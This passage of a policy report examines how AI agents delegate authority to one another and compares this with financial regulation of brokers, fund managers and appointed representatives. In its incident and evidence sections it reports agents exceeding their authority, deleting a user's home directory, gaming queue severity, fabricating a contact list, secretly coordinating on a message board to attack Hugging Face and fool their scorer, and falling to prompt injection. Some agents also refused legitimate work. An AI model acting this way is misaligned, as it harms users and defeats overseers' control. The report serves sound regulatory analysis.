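Xu and colleagues got worse results from a similar idea. They attached a list of permissions to the task and let each agent narrow it before passing it on. This stopped every reserved action, but the agents cut the permissions so far that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the work required. Checking each action against the user's original request worked better. It reduced reserved actions for every model, though it didn't eliminate them, and blocked at most 3.5% of the required ones. Limiting authority without stopping the work is a design problem in its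 own right, so a simple legal duty to "pass on less" looks risky.

The attenuation rule would not have enforced the shared cap, because every credit was within the issuing agent's limit. Enforcing the cap requires someone to keep a running total. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main remaining gaps.

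### How much does excess permission matter?

Agents often start with far more access than they need. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined four widely used tools for building and connecting agents. Three had no built-in limits on what one agent could pass to another. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, had some protections but did not narrow permissions at each handover.

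Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated an attacker taking over a sub-agent. When the sub-agent held a copy of the main agent's token, it could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulation. When its permissions were limited to its task, it could reach an average of 1.5. The size of that gap depends on how many actions the simulation included, because an unlimited token reaches all of them. Both work for a company that sells software to control agents' permissions. Their finding about the three tools is easier to rely on because anyone can check the code, but it describes default settings, not what companies do with them.

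Agents also don't always use the access they have. In Kanchi's other simulation, two agents prepared software releases on shared machines, and each could cancel the other's work. Kanchi kept their permissions the same throughout and ran every condition 52 times with each of three models. When the agents' list of options did not mention cancelling the other's work, they never did it. When the list included that option and described its benefit, and the agents were competing, the three models did it in 18, 48 and 52 of their 52 runs. The wording of the list largely determined whether agents interfered with each other, so a regulator who looked only at permissions would have seen no difference between the conditions.

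Relying on agents to check permissions themselves doesn't seem safe yet. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents could use company records to determine if a request was authorised. The best of 11 model configurations reached a paired success rate of 59.8% on 100 difficult tasks. Some models read protected records before checking whether they were allowed to, while others refused legitimate work. On a separate set of tasks, telling the agents which checks to make raised success to between 97% and 100% for all four models tested. Adding these instructions takes little effort, and a company could do it without any new law.

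The same is true of most controls in these experiments. One organisation ran all the agents, so it could change the software itself. The argument for regulation is stronger when three companies run A, B and C and none of them can fix the whole chain.

### The Drift theft and two smaller incidents

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the companies had connected to their accounts and that was made by the software company Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. According to the law firm MWE's client note, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025.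 The stolen tokens also connected Drift to other services, including Google Workspace.

A registry entry would probably have changed nothing. Chatting with sales prospects isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and an entry wouldn't have shown who had connected Drift or what access they had given it.

A rule on handovers could have helped. Each company had given Drift lasting access to its data, and the thieves used that access for about ten days. Tokens that expired quickly, or that worked only from Salesloft's own systems, would have been much less useful to them. A record of each connection would also have made the clean-up easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group advised organisations to review every outside service connected to Drift and replace its credentials, which is slow work without such a record.

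But the theft supports limits on lasting access for any software, including agents, more than it supports a special regime for AI agents. The thieves took the tokens from a software company, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's AI misbehaved or that Drift had passed its access to another agent. An ordinary program with the same tokens would have been just as exposed.

A chain of agents did play a part in a July 2026 incident. Xu and colleagues report that a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the problem to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a safety document warning that Sol could go beyond what users intended and take destructive actions.

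Disclosure therefore worked about as well as it could, and the user lost the files anyway. It's hard to see what a registry entry could have added to the developer's public warning. A handover limit that confined the sub-agent to the one folder would have prevented the loss. However, the agents were all part of OpenAI's own product, and a rule requiring safe default settings in coding tools would have had the same effect and been simpler to enforce.

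Kanchi describes a similar weakness at Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. The project used an agent to sort incoming problem reports, and that agent shared credentials with the system that publishes new versions. An attacker used prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an agent will read), which led to an unauthorised release. A registry entry for the model would not have revealed the shared credentials. Giving the agent access only to the problem reports would have contained the attack.

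In the Drift and Cline cases, a company gave the access that mattered to its own agent or supplier. Neither case needed a second agent. A regime that covered only handovers between agents would have missed both, so it should also cover the handover that starts the chain.

### Harm that a rule on handovers would miss

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which grew out of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, is a problem for both approaches. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software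 that scored them.

These agents formed chains of a sort. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments it sent them. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

No person had authorised any of this, so a register of approved handovers would have been empty. A rule limiting what each agent could pass on would also have done little, because the agents were already working around the limits on their access. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Better isolation, closer monitoring and tasks the agents could complete might have helped.

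A product registry would also have helped little, because one of the models was internal to OpenAI and the test was not a product for sale. Duties on developers, such as New York's rules on internal use of models, fit this case better. They might not have prevented the break-in, but they would at least have made the right company answerable.

Agents can also mislead each other without exceeding their permissions. Reid and colleagues describe an incident at AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Labels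 showing where each file came from would have helped, but limits on delegated authority would not.

Kanchi found a more deliberate form of harm within permitted limits, in which some agents exaggerated the severity of their own incident to get ahead in the queue. The controls didn't stop this because the agents were allowed to change the severity setting. In one run, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

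Many failures involve only one agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than it was asked to do, and developed them into 286 test tasks. In one, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. Making the models reason for longer barely changed the rate.

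This is far above the 0.4% that Xu and colleagues found for single agents, but the figures aren't comparable because Xu's users stated clearly which actions they were reserving, whereas Zhang's tasks often required the agent to work out what the user would not want. Many of Zhang's tasks also added pressure. Even so, Xu's experiment doesn't show that agents are safe until they start delegating. In Zhang's tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0% compared with 21.6%), although this doesn't prove that consulting was the cause.

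A person giving an agent a task is also a handover, so a chain-based rule could in principle cover Zhang's cases. But the fault lies mostly in how a model interprets an instruction, and better models might fix it sooner than regulators could. Kanchi's results offer some support for this. Two newer Claude models never interfered with the other agent in 100 runs, including a version of the test in which two other models, one of them an older Claude, did so in 9 runs out of 10. However, the newer models mostly explained their restraint by calling interference harmful or unfair, and mentioned whose job it was only about 28% of the time. A model that holds back for those reasons might still exceed its authority when it sees no harm in doing so. One of the newer models may also have recognised that it was in a test.

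### Nobody knows how often this happens

None of these percentages estimates how often agents cause harm in real use. Researchers design tasks where agents can fail and leave the forbidden action available, since they would learn little otherwise. Kanchi could raise the rate for one model from zero to 100% by changing what was on a list and how the reward worked. Real companies also have managers, banks and customers who catch mistakes. Even in the discount simulation, later steps caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer.

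The largest gap in the evidence is handovers between companies, the main reason for wanting a chain-based regime. These experiments all took place in simulated workplaces controlled by one research team. None involved separate companies with their own contracts, records and reasons to withhold information, and none measured how often an investigation fails because nobody can identify the agents involved. Ma and colleagues built an auditing agent that found all 44 planted failures in a set of 100 runs, but it had the full record of each workflow, which an official investigating A, B and C would lack.

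Public incidents are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs. A deleted home directory or a theft affecting hundreds of companies attracts attention, but a manufacturer that overpays by €600 may blame the supplier and never learn that C existed. METR's researchers have documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour at the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Even if every AI developer did this, the logs would mostly cover the developers' own agents, not those that manufacturers, banks and shops run.

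There is no count of handovers either, so even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show what share of handovers cause harm. Before deciding on a full regime, a government could start collecting some of the missing data by requiring reports of serious incidents to name the agents involved, the companies running them and the access each agent had.

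## How financial regulators control delegated authority

Licensed financial firms have long let others act in their name or through their access. A delegated-authority regime is the set of rules under which regulators allow this. Stock exchanges, investment funds and UK financial advisers each have one. All three keep the licensed firm responsible for those it lets in, but they differ a good deal in what the firm must check, whether access can pass further down a chain, and how quickly someone can cut off that access.

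### Trading through a broker's access

Only members can trade directly on a US stock exchange, and members must be registered brokers or dealers. A hedge fund that wants to send its own orders at high speed therefore uses a broker's access. It marks its orders with the broker's market participant identifier, a code the exchange uses to identify which member is trading. The broker is legally responsible for everything that happens under that code.

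Some brokers used to let customers' orders reach the exchange without checking them, which was about as careless as agent A giving agent B its own payment token. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the US securities regulator's new rule, calls this "naked" access. Some of these brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

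The SEC banned naked access through Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker has to do the following:

1. Approve in advance the people and accounts that may use its access.
2. Set a credit or capital limit for each customer, and one for itself.
3. Reject any order that would exceed a limit, that has an implausible price or size, that looks like a duplicate, or that is for a security the customer may not trade.
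4. Send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.
5. Review the whole arrangement at least once a year, after which the chief executive certifies that it complies.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with one narrow exception. If the customer is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better, the first broker can assign it some of the regulatory compliance checks by written contract, after a thorough review. The first broker cannot assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the checks.

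During the consultation, some firms argued that exchanges should run the checks, because an exchange sees every order and would treat them all alike. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but left the duty with the brokers. Some private trading platforms admit customers who aren't brokers, with no outside broker in between, so the SEC put the duty on the broker that operates the platform. It also excused brokers that only forward orders between exchanges from most of the checks, because another broker has just done them, but they must still catch errors and duplicates. The SEC looked for a licensed firm at the last point before the trade and tried to avoid repeating the same check at every step. Both ideas would be useful for agents, although it is harder to find the licensed firm when A, B and C all belong to software companies.

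### What pre-trade limits are for: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule took effect, one of its systems, an order router, malfunctioned. The router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the fault. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned the old code on. The old code had originally counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when a parent order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending child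 orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want and lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. One attempted repair made matters worse because Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

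Knight also checked orders before they reached the router, but the router generated the extra orders, and there were hardly any checks between it and the market. For agents, this suggests putting the limit after the last point where a task can be split or copied, which in the purchasing example is the payment service. A limit inside A would not catch C paying the same invoice a thousand times.

The fault was in Knight's own software rather than in a customer's borrowed access, so the case supports automatic limits on fast systems more than it supports rules on delegation between companies. It also shows how a firm can comply in form without properly assessing its risks. Knight's first review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The SEC also found the chief executive's certificate inadequate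 because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight settled for $12 million, according to NYU Law's database entry on the case, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

### When a broker's client has clients of its own

In the EU, the same practice is called direct electronic access. Article 17(5) of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, makes the firm that provides access responsible for ensuring that its clients follow the rules. Only an authorised investment firm or a bank may provide this access. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the details, and the UK government reproduces the relevant chapter as *Direct Electronic Access*.

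Before connecting a client, the provider must review the client's ownership, trading strategies, systems, past behaviour, expected volume and ability to pay, and find out who at the client would handle errors. It bases the client's limits on this review. Every order must pass through the provider's own checks, even if the client runs its own, and only the provider may change the settings of its checks. The provider gives each client, trading desk and trader an identification code, and records their orders, changes and cancellations. It must be able to block a single order, stop all of a client's orders or suspend the client. Each year it reassesses its clients' systems on the basis of risk, and considers whether any client has said it wants to pass on its access.

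The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to publish the conditions on which members may give clients access. Exchanges can suspend a member or a trader, and in some circumstances cancel a member's unexecuted orders. If a client's orders bypass the member's systems, the exchange must authorise the arrangement first.

EU law lets a client pass its access on to its own clients, which is called sub-delegation. Suppose a bank gives access to a small broker, and the broker passes it on to a fund. The bank has to make sure the broker vets its clients at least as carefully as the bank vets the broker. The bank must also be able to tell the fund's orders apart from those of the broker's other clients, but it doesn't have to know who the fund is.

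The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has made this gap less serious than it looks. Under ESMA's *Suitability checks and controls of DEA provider* (2017), the bank is responsible for the fund's conduct as well as the broker's. It may not serve either unless all the relevant information can reach the regulator on request, and it should have the broker's contracts give it access to information on the fund's trading. The bank can therefore run the arrangement without knowing the fund's name, as long as somebody can supply it when a regulator asks.

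According to ESMA's (2021) report on algorithmic trading, the bank also keeps its code instead of giving it to the fund. The bank adds the code to the order just before sending it to the exchange, so the fund never holds anything that the exchange would accept by itself. This is much safer than forwarding a token from one agent to the next. Some firms told ESMA that sub-delegation was rare, while others, including large banks and brokers, said it was frequent and important because it lets smaller brokers reach many exchanges without joining each one.

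ESMA returned to the subject after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA (2026) told supervisors that firms should limit the parent order as well as each child order, because small child orders can add up to more than the limit. Firms also need "hard blocks" that a trader can't override or get around by slicing up an order, and ESMA recommends softer warnings at lower thresholds. The order that A split among three suppliers raises the same problem.

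The briefing also covers AI used for trading, which isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so an AI trading agent doesn't have to go into the EU database. It still falls under the trading rules on limits, testing and responsibility. An investment firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for complying with these rules. This matters because unregulated companies increasingly develop and sell such algorithms, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. This is perhaps the clearest existing case of regulators controlling an agent through the access it uses, with no registry entry for the agent itself.

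### Fund managers and the "letter-box" ban

Delegation by fund managers is slower and involves far fewer handovers. The EU's directive on alternative investment fund managers covers managers of hedge funds, private equity funds and similar investments. A manager in Luxembourg might delegate the choice of investments to a specialist in New York. Article 20 of the directive sets the conditions for this delegation (full text with recent changes marked by the law firm Elvinger Hoss Prussen, 2024).

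The manager must notify its national regulator before the delegation takes effect. It must have objective reasons for its whole delegation structure and be able to show that it chose a capable delegate with care. If it delegates choosing investments or managing risk, the delegate must normally be a supervised asset manager; otherwise, the regulator must approve the arrangement first. Throughout the delegation, the manager must be able to monitor the delegate, give it further instructions and end the arrangement at once if investors' interests require it.

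The New York firm can pass work on only if the Luxembourg manager has agreed beforehand and has notified the regulator. The same conditions apply each time a later delegate passes work on. Nobody in this chain can be anonymous, unlike the fund at the end of a trading chain. Simmons & Simmons' *AIFMD 2.0 Overview note Authorisation of AIFMs and Delegation* (2025) adds that neither delegation nor sub-delegation affects the manager's liability to the fund and its investors.

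A manager also may not delegate so much that it becomes a "letter-box entity", a licensed company that does almost nothing itself. A supplementary EU regulation treats a manager as a letter-box if any of these is true:

- It no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise its delegates.
- It can no longer take the key decisions that belong to senior management.
- It has lost its contractual rights to inspect its delegates, get information from them or give them instructions.
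- Its delegates do substantially more of the investment management than it does.

The 2024 amendments extended the ban to the extra services that some managers provide. They also require a manager to have at least two people running its business full-time, according to a summary by AIMA, an industry trade association.

The attenuation rule has no equivalent to this ban. It limits how much authority each agent receives, but a company could follow it and still have nobody who understands what its agents are doing or could take over from them. If the manufacturer dismissed its buyers and left A to decide what to order, it would be a letter-box even if every credential in the chain were narrow enough. A minimum of two people would be arbitrary for most companies, but the tests about expertise and contractual rights would transfer more easily.

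The amendments also require much more detailed reports to regulators. Managers will have to name their delegates and sub-delegates, describe the work each one does, and give the start and end dates of the arrangements. They must report the share of a fund's assets that delegates manage, the number of staff who oversee them, and the problems found in reviews. These duties apply from 16 April 2027, in the second of two stages set by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024). It is not yet known how useful the reports will be, but they will come close to an official list of handovers. Regulators can ask for such a list in fund management because a typical arrangement lasts for years.

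### Appointed representatives in the UK

In the UK, a company or person can sell or advise on some financial products without a licence by becoming the "appointed representative" of a licensed firm. Hogan Lovells' *Appointed representatives* explains that this is possible because the licensed firm agrees to take responsibility. UK law calls that firm the "principal", which broadly matches the term's meaning for agents, since the representative acts on the firm's behalf. Freeths' *HM Treasury unveils landmark overhaul of the Appointed Representatives Regime* reports about 34,000 representatives and 2,400 principals, or roughly 14 representatives per principal.

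The principal firm must first be satisfied that the representative is suitable and solvent, and must accept responsibility for it in writing. Since 2022 it has also had to give the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, 30 days' notice of an appointment. REG UK's *Principal Firms Time to Act* (2022) lists the other duties introduced that year. The firm must review each representative's activities, business and senior managers annually, send the FCA yearly figures on its complaints and revenue, and be clear about when it would end the relationship. Customers can look up a representative's principal on the FCA's public register. Only a licensed firm can be a principal, so a representative generally can't appoint its own representatives, and the chain stops after one handover.

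The UK formally has a registry and holds the firm at the top fully responsible, but the results have been poor. The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime*, the consultation that led to the 2022 rules, reported that principal firms generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases on average than other licensed firms. When it adopted the rules, the FCA added that principals and their representatives accounted for 61% of the value of claims on the UK's compensation scheme from 2018 to mid-2019, when claims totalled £1.1 billion.

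These figures don't prove that delegation caused the harm. They include the principal firms' own business, and firms that choose to appoint representatives may sell different products from other firms. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because complaints and cases were also higher per pound of revenue. The compensation figure is also worrying because the scheme pays customers when a financial firm can't. In those cases, the principal's responsibility gave customers little protection. A rule that makes one company answer for a whole chain needs some assurance that the company can pay.

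Enforcement was rare too. The FCA's *FOI9539*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, lists 13 enforcement cases on the oversight of representatives that the regulator closed between 2019 and 2021. Only one led to a sanction. The FCA closed eight because the misconduct wasn't serious enough and dealt with the other four by other means, such as supervision.

It is too early to say whether the 2022 rules have worked. FX News Group's *FCA says there’s “more to do” in oversight of Appointed Representatives* reports that the FCA surveyed 251 principal firms, studied documents from 23 of them, and concluded that oversight was improving but needed more work. The FCA's *Improving oversight of Appointed Representatives* reports that the regulator opened 2,425 supervisory cases linked to representatives in 2023 and 3,199 in 2024, according to the newer of its two counting methods. The increase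 could reflect more misconduct or more attention from the regulator. The FCA marks it as an improvement, apparently because it had set out to intervene more.

HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), a consultation published in February, proposes requiring firms to get the FCA's permission before they appoint representatives. The proposals would also bring representatives under the rules that make individual senior managers accountable. By April the consultation had closed and the Treasury was reviewing the responses, according to Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026).

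A principal firm is responsible only for the business it has accepted. If a representative sells something else, the customer may have nobody to complain about except the representative. Another proposal would let the UK's financial ombudsman hear such complaints against the representative directly (Simmonds, Pervez and Simpson, 2026, *Appointed Representatives*). Any rule on AI agents will face the same problem, because exceeding the permitted scope is one of the main things that goes wrong with them. A rule that made the principal answer only for what it authorised would fail in the cases where people need it most.

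### Five functions that the regimes share

The three regimes developed separately, for different kinds of business, but each has rules that do the same five jobs.

| Function | Access to exchanges | Fund managers | Appointed representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Approved users; in the EU, a code for each client and a separate order flow for each client's client | Names of delegates and sub-delegates | Entry in a public register |
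| Limit | Automatic rejection of orders above set limits | Terms of the delegation, plus the letter-box ban | Only the business the firm has accepted |
| Record | Orders, changes, cancellations and alerts | Reviews of delegates; fuller reports from April 2027 | Annual reviews, complaints and revenue |
| Answer | The broker or bank that provides access | The manager | The principal firm, for accepted business |
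| Withdraw | The provider or the exchange can stop orders within moments | The manager can end the delegation at once | The firm ends the appointment |

Each function seems to be more or less strict depending on the others. EU law tolerates an unnamed fund at the end of a trading chain because the bank checks every order automatically and can cut the fund off. Nobody can automatically check whether a representative is giving a pensioner bad advice, so the UK regime relies on knowing who the representative is and bars the representative from passing its authority on. A regime for agents could balance its controls in the same way. It might let B bring in an unfamiliar agent for a €50 purchase under a hard spending limit, but require the manufacturer's consent before any agent delegates the ranking of job applicants.

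Brokers, fund managers and principal firms must each be licensed or registered before they can delegate anything, and regulators keep lists of those that are. Regulators and customers can use these lists to identify the firm responsible, while the rules on delegation govern what that firm can pass to others. Financial regulation is therefore not a precedent for entirely replacing registries with rules on delegation chains.

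In a 2021 report, ESMA proposed licensing fewer of the clients with direct access to an exchange and giving regulators a better list of who they are. EU law required these clients to have a full licence, even if they traded only for themselves. ESMA wanted to drop this requirement in most cases because it thought the access provider's duties gave enough protection at lower cost. Providers would also have to give regulators a list of everyone using their access, including clients of clients, and update it once a year. Most of the firms that responded objected to the list because regulators could already find many of the names in reports on individual trades. ESMA kept the proposal because those reports sometimes don't identify the user.

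### What changes when the delegate is an AI agent

The comparison with AI agents is weaker because financial delegates are few and known, work under contract, and seldom change. A principal firm with 14 representatives can visit each of them, and 30 days' notice is a minor inconvenience when an appointment lasts for years. An AI agent might choose another agent in seconds, use it once and never use it again. A representative who misbehaves can also lose their livelihood, while an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose, although the company that runs it does.

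Requiring notice, individual consent and prior vetting for each handover would therefore be impractical for most agent chains. Some of these checks can apply to the company behind an agent instead of the agent itself. The manufacturer could check the companies that run B and C once a year and let A choose freely among their agents. It could also give standing consent to certain kinds of handover, as EU data-protection law lets a company agree in advance to its supplier's use of further suppliers. Either approach provides less protection, because an agent can change its model or tools between annual checks.

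Limits are the control best suited to the speed of AI agents, since brokers already apply them to thousands of orders a second. They work well in trading partly because an order is simple: it names a security, a quantity and a price, and a computer can check each against what is permitted. An A2A message doesn't name the action requested, so a computer has much less to check. Payments, access to a particular folder and the number of messages an agent sends are simple enough to check in the same way, but an instruction such as "Rank these applicants fairly" is not. For tasks like that, a hard limit can restrict what data the agent sees and what it can do with the result, but it can't ensure that the agent does the job well.

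Record-keeping also works for AI agents, because software can log each handover as quickly as it makes one. Identification works in a reduced form. The useful precedent is the trading chain, in which the bank labels each flow of orders and can get the name behind a label when a regulator asks for it. That arrangement depends on contracts at every step, which agents that have just found each other may not have.

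Holding a company responsible for the chain doesn't depend on speed, so in principle this approach carries over completely to AI agents, but it can be hard to find a company to hold responsible. A hedge fund can only reach an exchange through a licensed firm, which regulators can hold responsible. Agents that spend money are in a similar position, because at some point a bank or payment company has to move the money. Agents that sort CVs, write to customers or delete files can usually do so without going through a licensed firm. Rules modelled on finance would therefore fit the purchase of parts much better than the hiring decision, even though, of the two, the EU treats only hiring as high-risk.

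Withdrawing permission works if the final service checks the agent's permission each time, as an exchange does, because somebody can then cancel it in one place. It works less well if C has already passed part of the job to agents that nobody upstream knows about. In explaining the EU trading rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) says that a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. Somebody also has to decide when to withdraw permission. Knight's staff could see the positions building up but had no instructions on when to disconnect the router, and they spent the 45 minutes trying to repair it while it kept trading.

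## Choosing which handovers to regulate and who answers for them

The US market access rule covers every order sent through a broker's market access and makes the broker responsible for it. Lawmakers who want a similar rule for AI agents have no such natural boundary and, outside payments, often no licensed firm controlling access. They have to decide which handovers are serious enough to carry a duty and which company must fulfil it. These decisions are connected, because a duty is only useful if the company that holds it can tell when it applies.

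### What should trigger a duty

Many handovers are trivial, such as a request for today's exchange rate. A regime therefore needs a trigger, which is a fact about a handover that creates a duty, such as recording it, capping it or asking the principal first. The table applies five possible triggers to the purchase of parts for up to €10,000, with €5,000 as an illustrative threshold. It assumes that the manufacturer runs A itself, B may only search for a supplier, and C pays by bank transfer.

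| Trigger | Buyer to A | A to B (search) | B to C (payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to spend more than €5,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| An action that nobody can reliably undo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crossing company lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| A use on the AI Act's high-risk list | No | No | No |

The amount of money involved is the easiest trigger for software to check, but the law has to specify which amount. A only asks B to search, which involves no spending, but if A also forwards its own payment token, B can spend the manufacturer's money. A rule based only on the task would not cover this, so the trigger should be the most that the receiving agent could spend with what it has received. The law should also count all payments for the same task together. Otherwise, A could split a €9,000 order into three payments of €3,000 to keep each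 one under the threshold. Even then, a monetary threshold would not cover harm that has no price, such as a deleted folder or an unfair rejection.

The right threshold also depends on the duty. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, suggest that EU contract law could list transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. Their examples include selling core assets and making commitments above perhaps €1 million. That threshold would rightly exempt the manufacturer's purchase. A duty to keep a record could start at a few hundred euros, because software can do it cheaply.

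Tomašev and colleagues would apply stricter controls to tasks with irreversible effects. Their examples are executing a trade, deleting a database, and sending an email to an outsider rather than just drafting it. This rule would cover both C's payment and the deleted folder, which a spending threshold misses.

This test is hard to apply. Whether a mistaken payment by C can be undone depends on whether the recipient is an honest supplier or a thief, which nobody knows when C pays. Even B's search could do something irreversible, such as telling ten suppliers that the manufacturer is willing to pay €10,000. But if every outside email counts, some agents would trigger the duty hundreds of times a day.

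A list of actions would be cruder but more workable. German commercial law already has such a list for people. Hacker and Holweg note that a company's general agent has no authority to sell its land or the entire business. A list for AI agents might include bank transfers, permanent deletion and online publication.

Rules that apply when a task passes from one company to another best match the argument for chain-based regulation, since no single company can then see or repair the whole chain. But they would cover even simple requests for exchange rates and miss some of the clearest failures so far. The supervisor agents that lost users' restrictions in Xu and colleagues' experiment worked inside one organisation, and the sub-agent that deleted a user's home directory was part of the same OpenAI product as the agent that called it. Crossing company lines is therefore a better trigger for duties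 about information, such as recording who received a task, than for limits on what agents may do.

Personal data is too broad a trigger, because even an order for bolts usually includes the names and email addresses of a buyer and a salesperson. The high-risk list is too narrow, because it leaves out purchasing entirely, but it fits the hiring example well. It would fit better if the trigger were what an agent is doing rather than what its provider intended. B, which its provider sells as a general document sorter, would then come under the duty as soon as A sent it 300 CVs to rank. But B may have no information about what the ranking is for, so the manufacturer would have to label the task as recruitment at the start, and every agent would have to pass the label on.

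Any new trigger would add to the many that already exist. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and maps their actions to the EU laws they trigger, including the AI Act and rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

Combining triggers seems best, with a light duty for most handovers and heavier ones for a few. Every handover to another company could require a record of the parties. A handover that gives an agent authority to spend a large amount, or to do something on the list of irreversible actions, would also require a hard limit, even if one company ran all the agents. For high-risk uses, the deployer would have to approve each company that receives part of the task. A €50 purchase would need only a log entry. The thresholds would be guesses at first, because nobody has counted how often handovers of each kind cause harm.

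### How existing law deals with chains

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent is responsible for any sub-agent it appoints. This rule works well when A, B and C are people, but with software the result depends on who counts as the appointing agent. If A is the manufacturer's tool, the manufacturer itself appointed B, and no intermediary is responsible for that choice. If the company that provides A counts as the manufacturer's agent, that company appointed B and is responsible for it. A statute on AI agents would have to specify which of these interpretations applies.

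Roles can be unclear even among people. The Restatement, whose lead drafter was the law professor Deborah DeMott, says that somebody may be an agent, a sub-agent or a service provider, and that these roles can change during a transaction. C, which makes payments for anyone who asks, looks more like a service provider. If so, B's company might answer only for choosing C carelessly, not for everything C did.

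Kolt asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the person at the start of the chain, which the old rules don't settle for AI. In the purchase, reporting to both would at least have told the buyer that C existed. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for AI agents, but she wants to adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them.

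**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has more detailed rules on chains, which already bind many companies that use agents. The company that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". A company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor", and a processor's supplier is a "sub-processor". In the hiring example, if A's provider hosts A, the manufacturer would normally be the controller, A's provider the processor, and the companies that run B and C sub-processors.

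Article 28 requires A's provider to get the manufacturer's written authorisation before bringing in B's company. A general authorisation is enough, but A's provider must then announce any new or replacement sub-processor so that the manufacturer can object. A's provider must also impose the same data-protection duties on B's company by contract. If B's company breaches them, A's provider remains fully liable to the manufacturer.

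The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, interpreted these duties in Opinion 22/2024. It concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however far down the chain. How thoroughly they check each one can depend on the risk, and they don't have to routinely collect every contract.

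Under these rules, a manufacturer in the hiring example that doesn't know B exists is probably already failing a legal duty, and a data-protection authority could demand the list of sub-processors today. A also can't switch to an unknown company's agent within seconds if the manufacturer must first have a chance to object, so in practice it has to choose from an approved list. But the GDPR protects people's data, so it would do very little for a manufacturer that lost money on bolts.

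Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, shifts duties onto the manufacturer if it uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants. Hacker and Holweg read this to mean that the manufacturer, not the company that made the agent, generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

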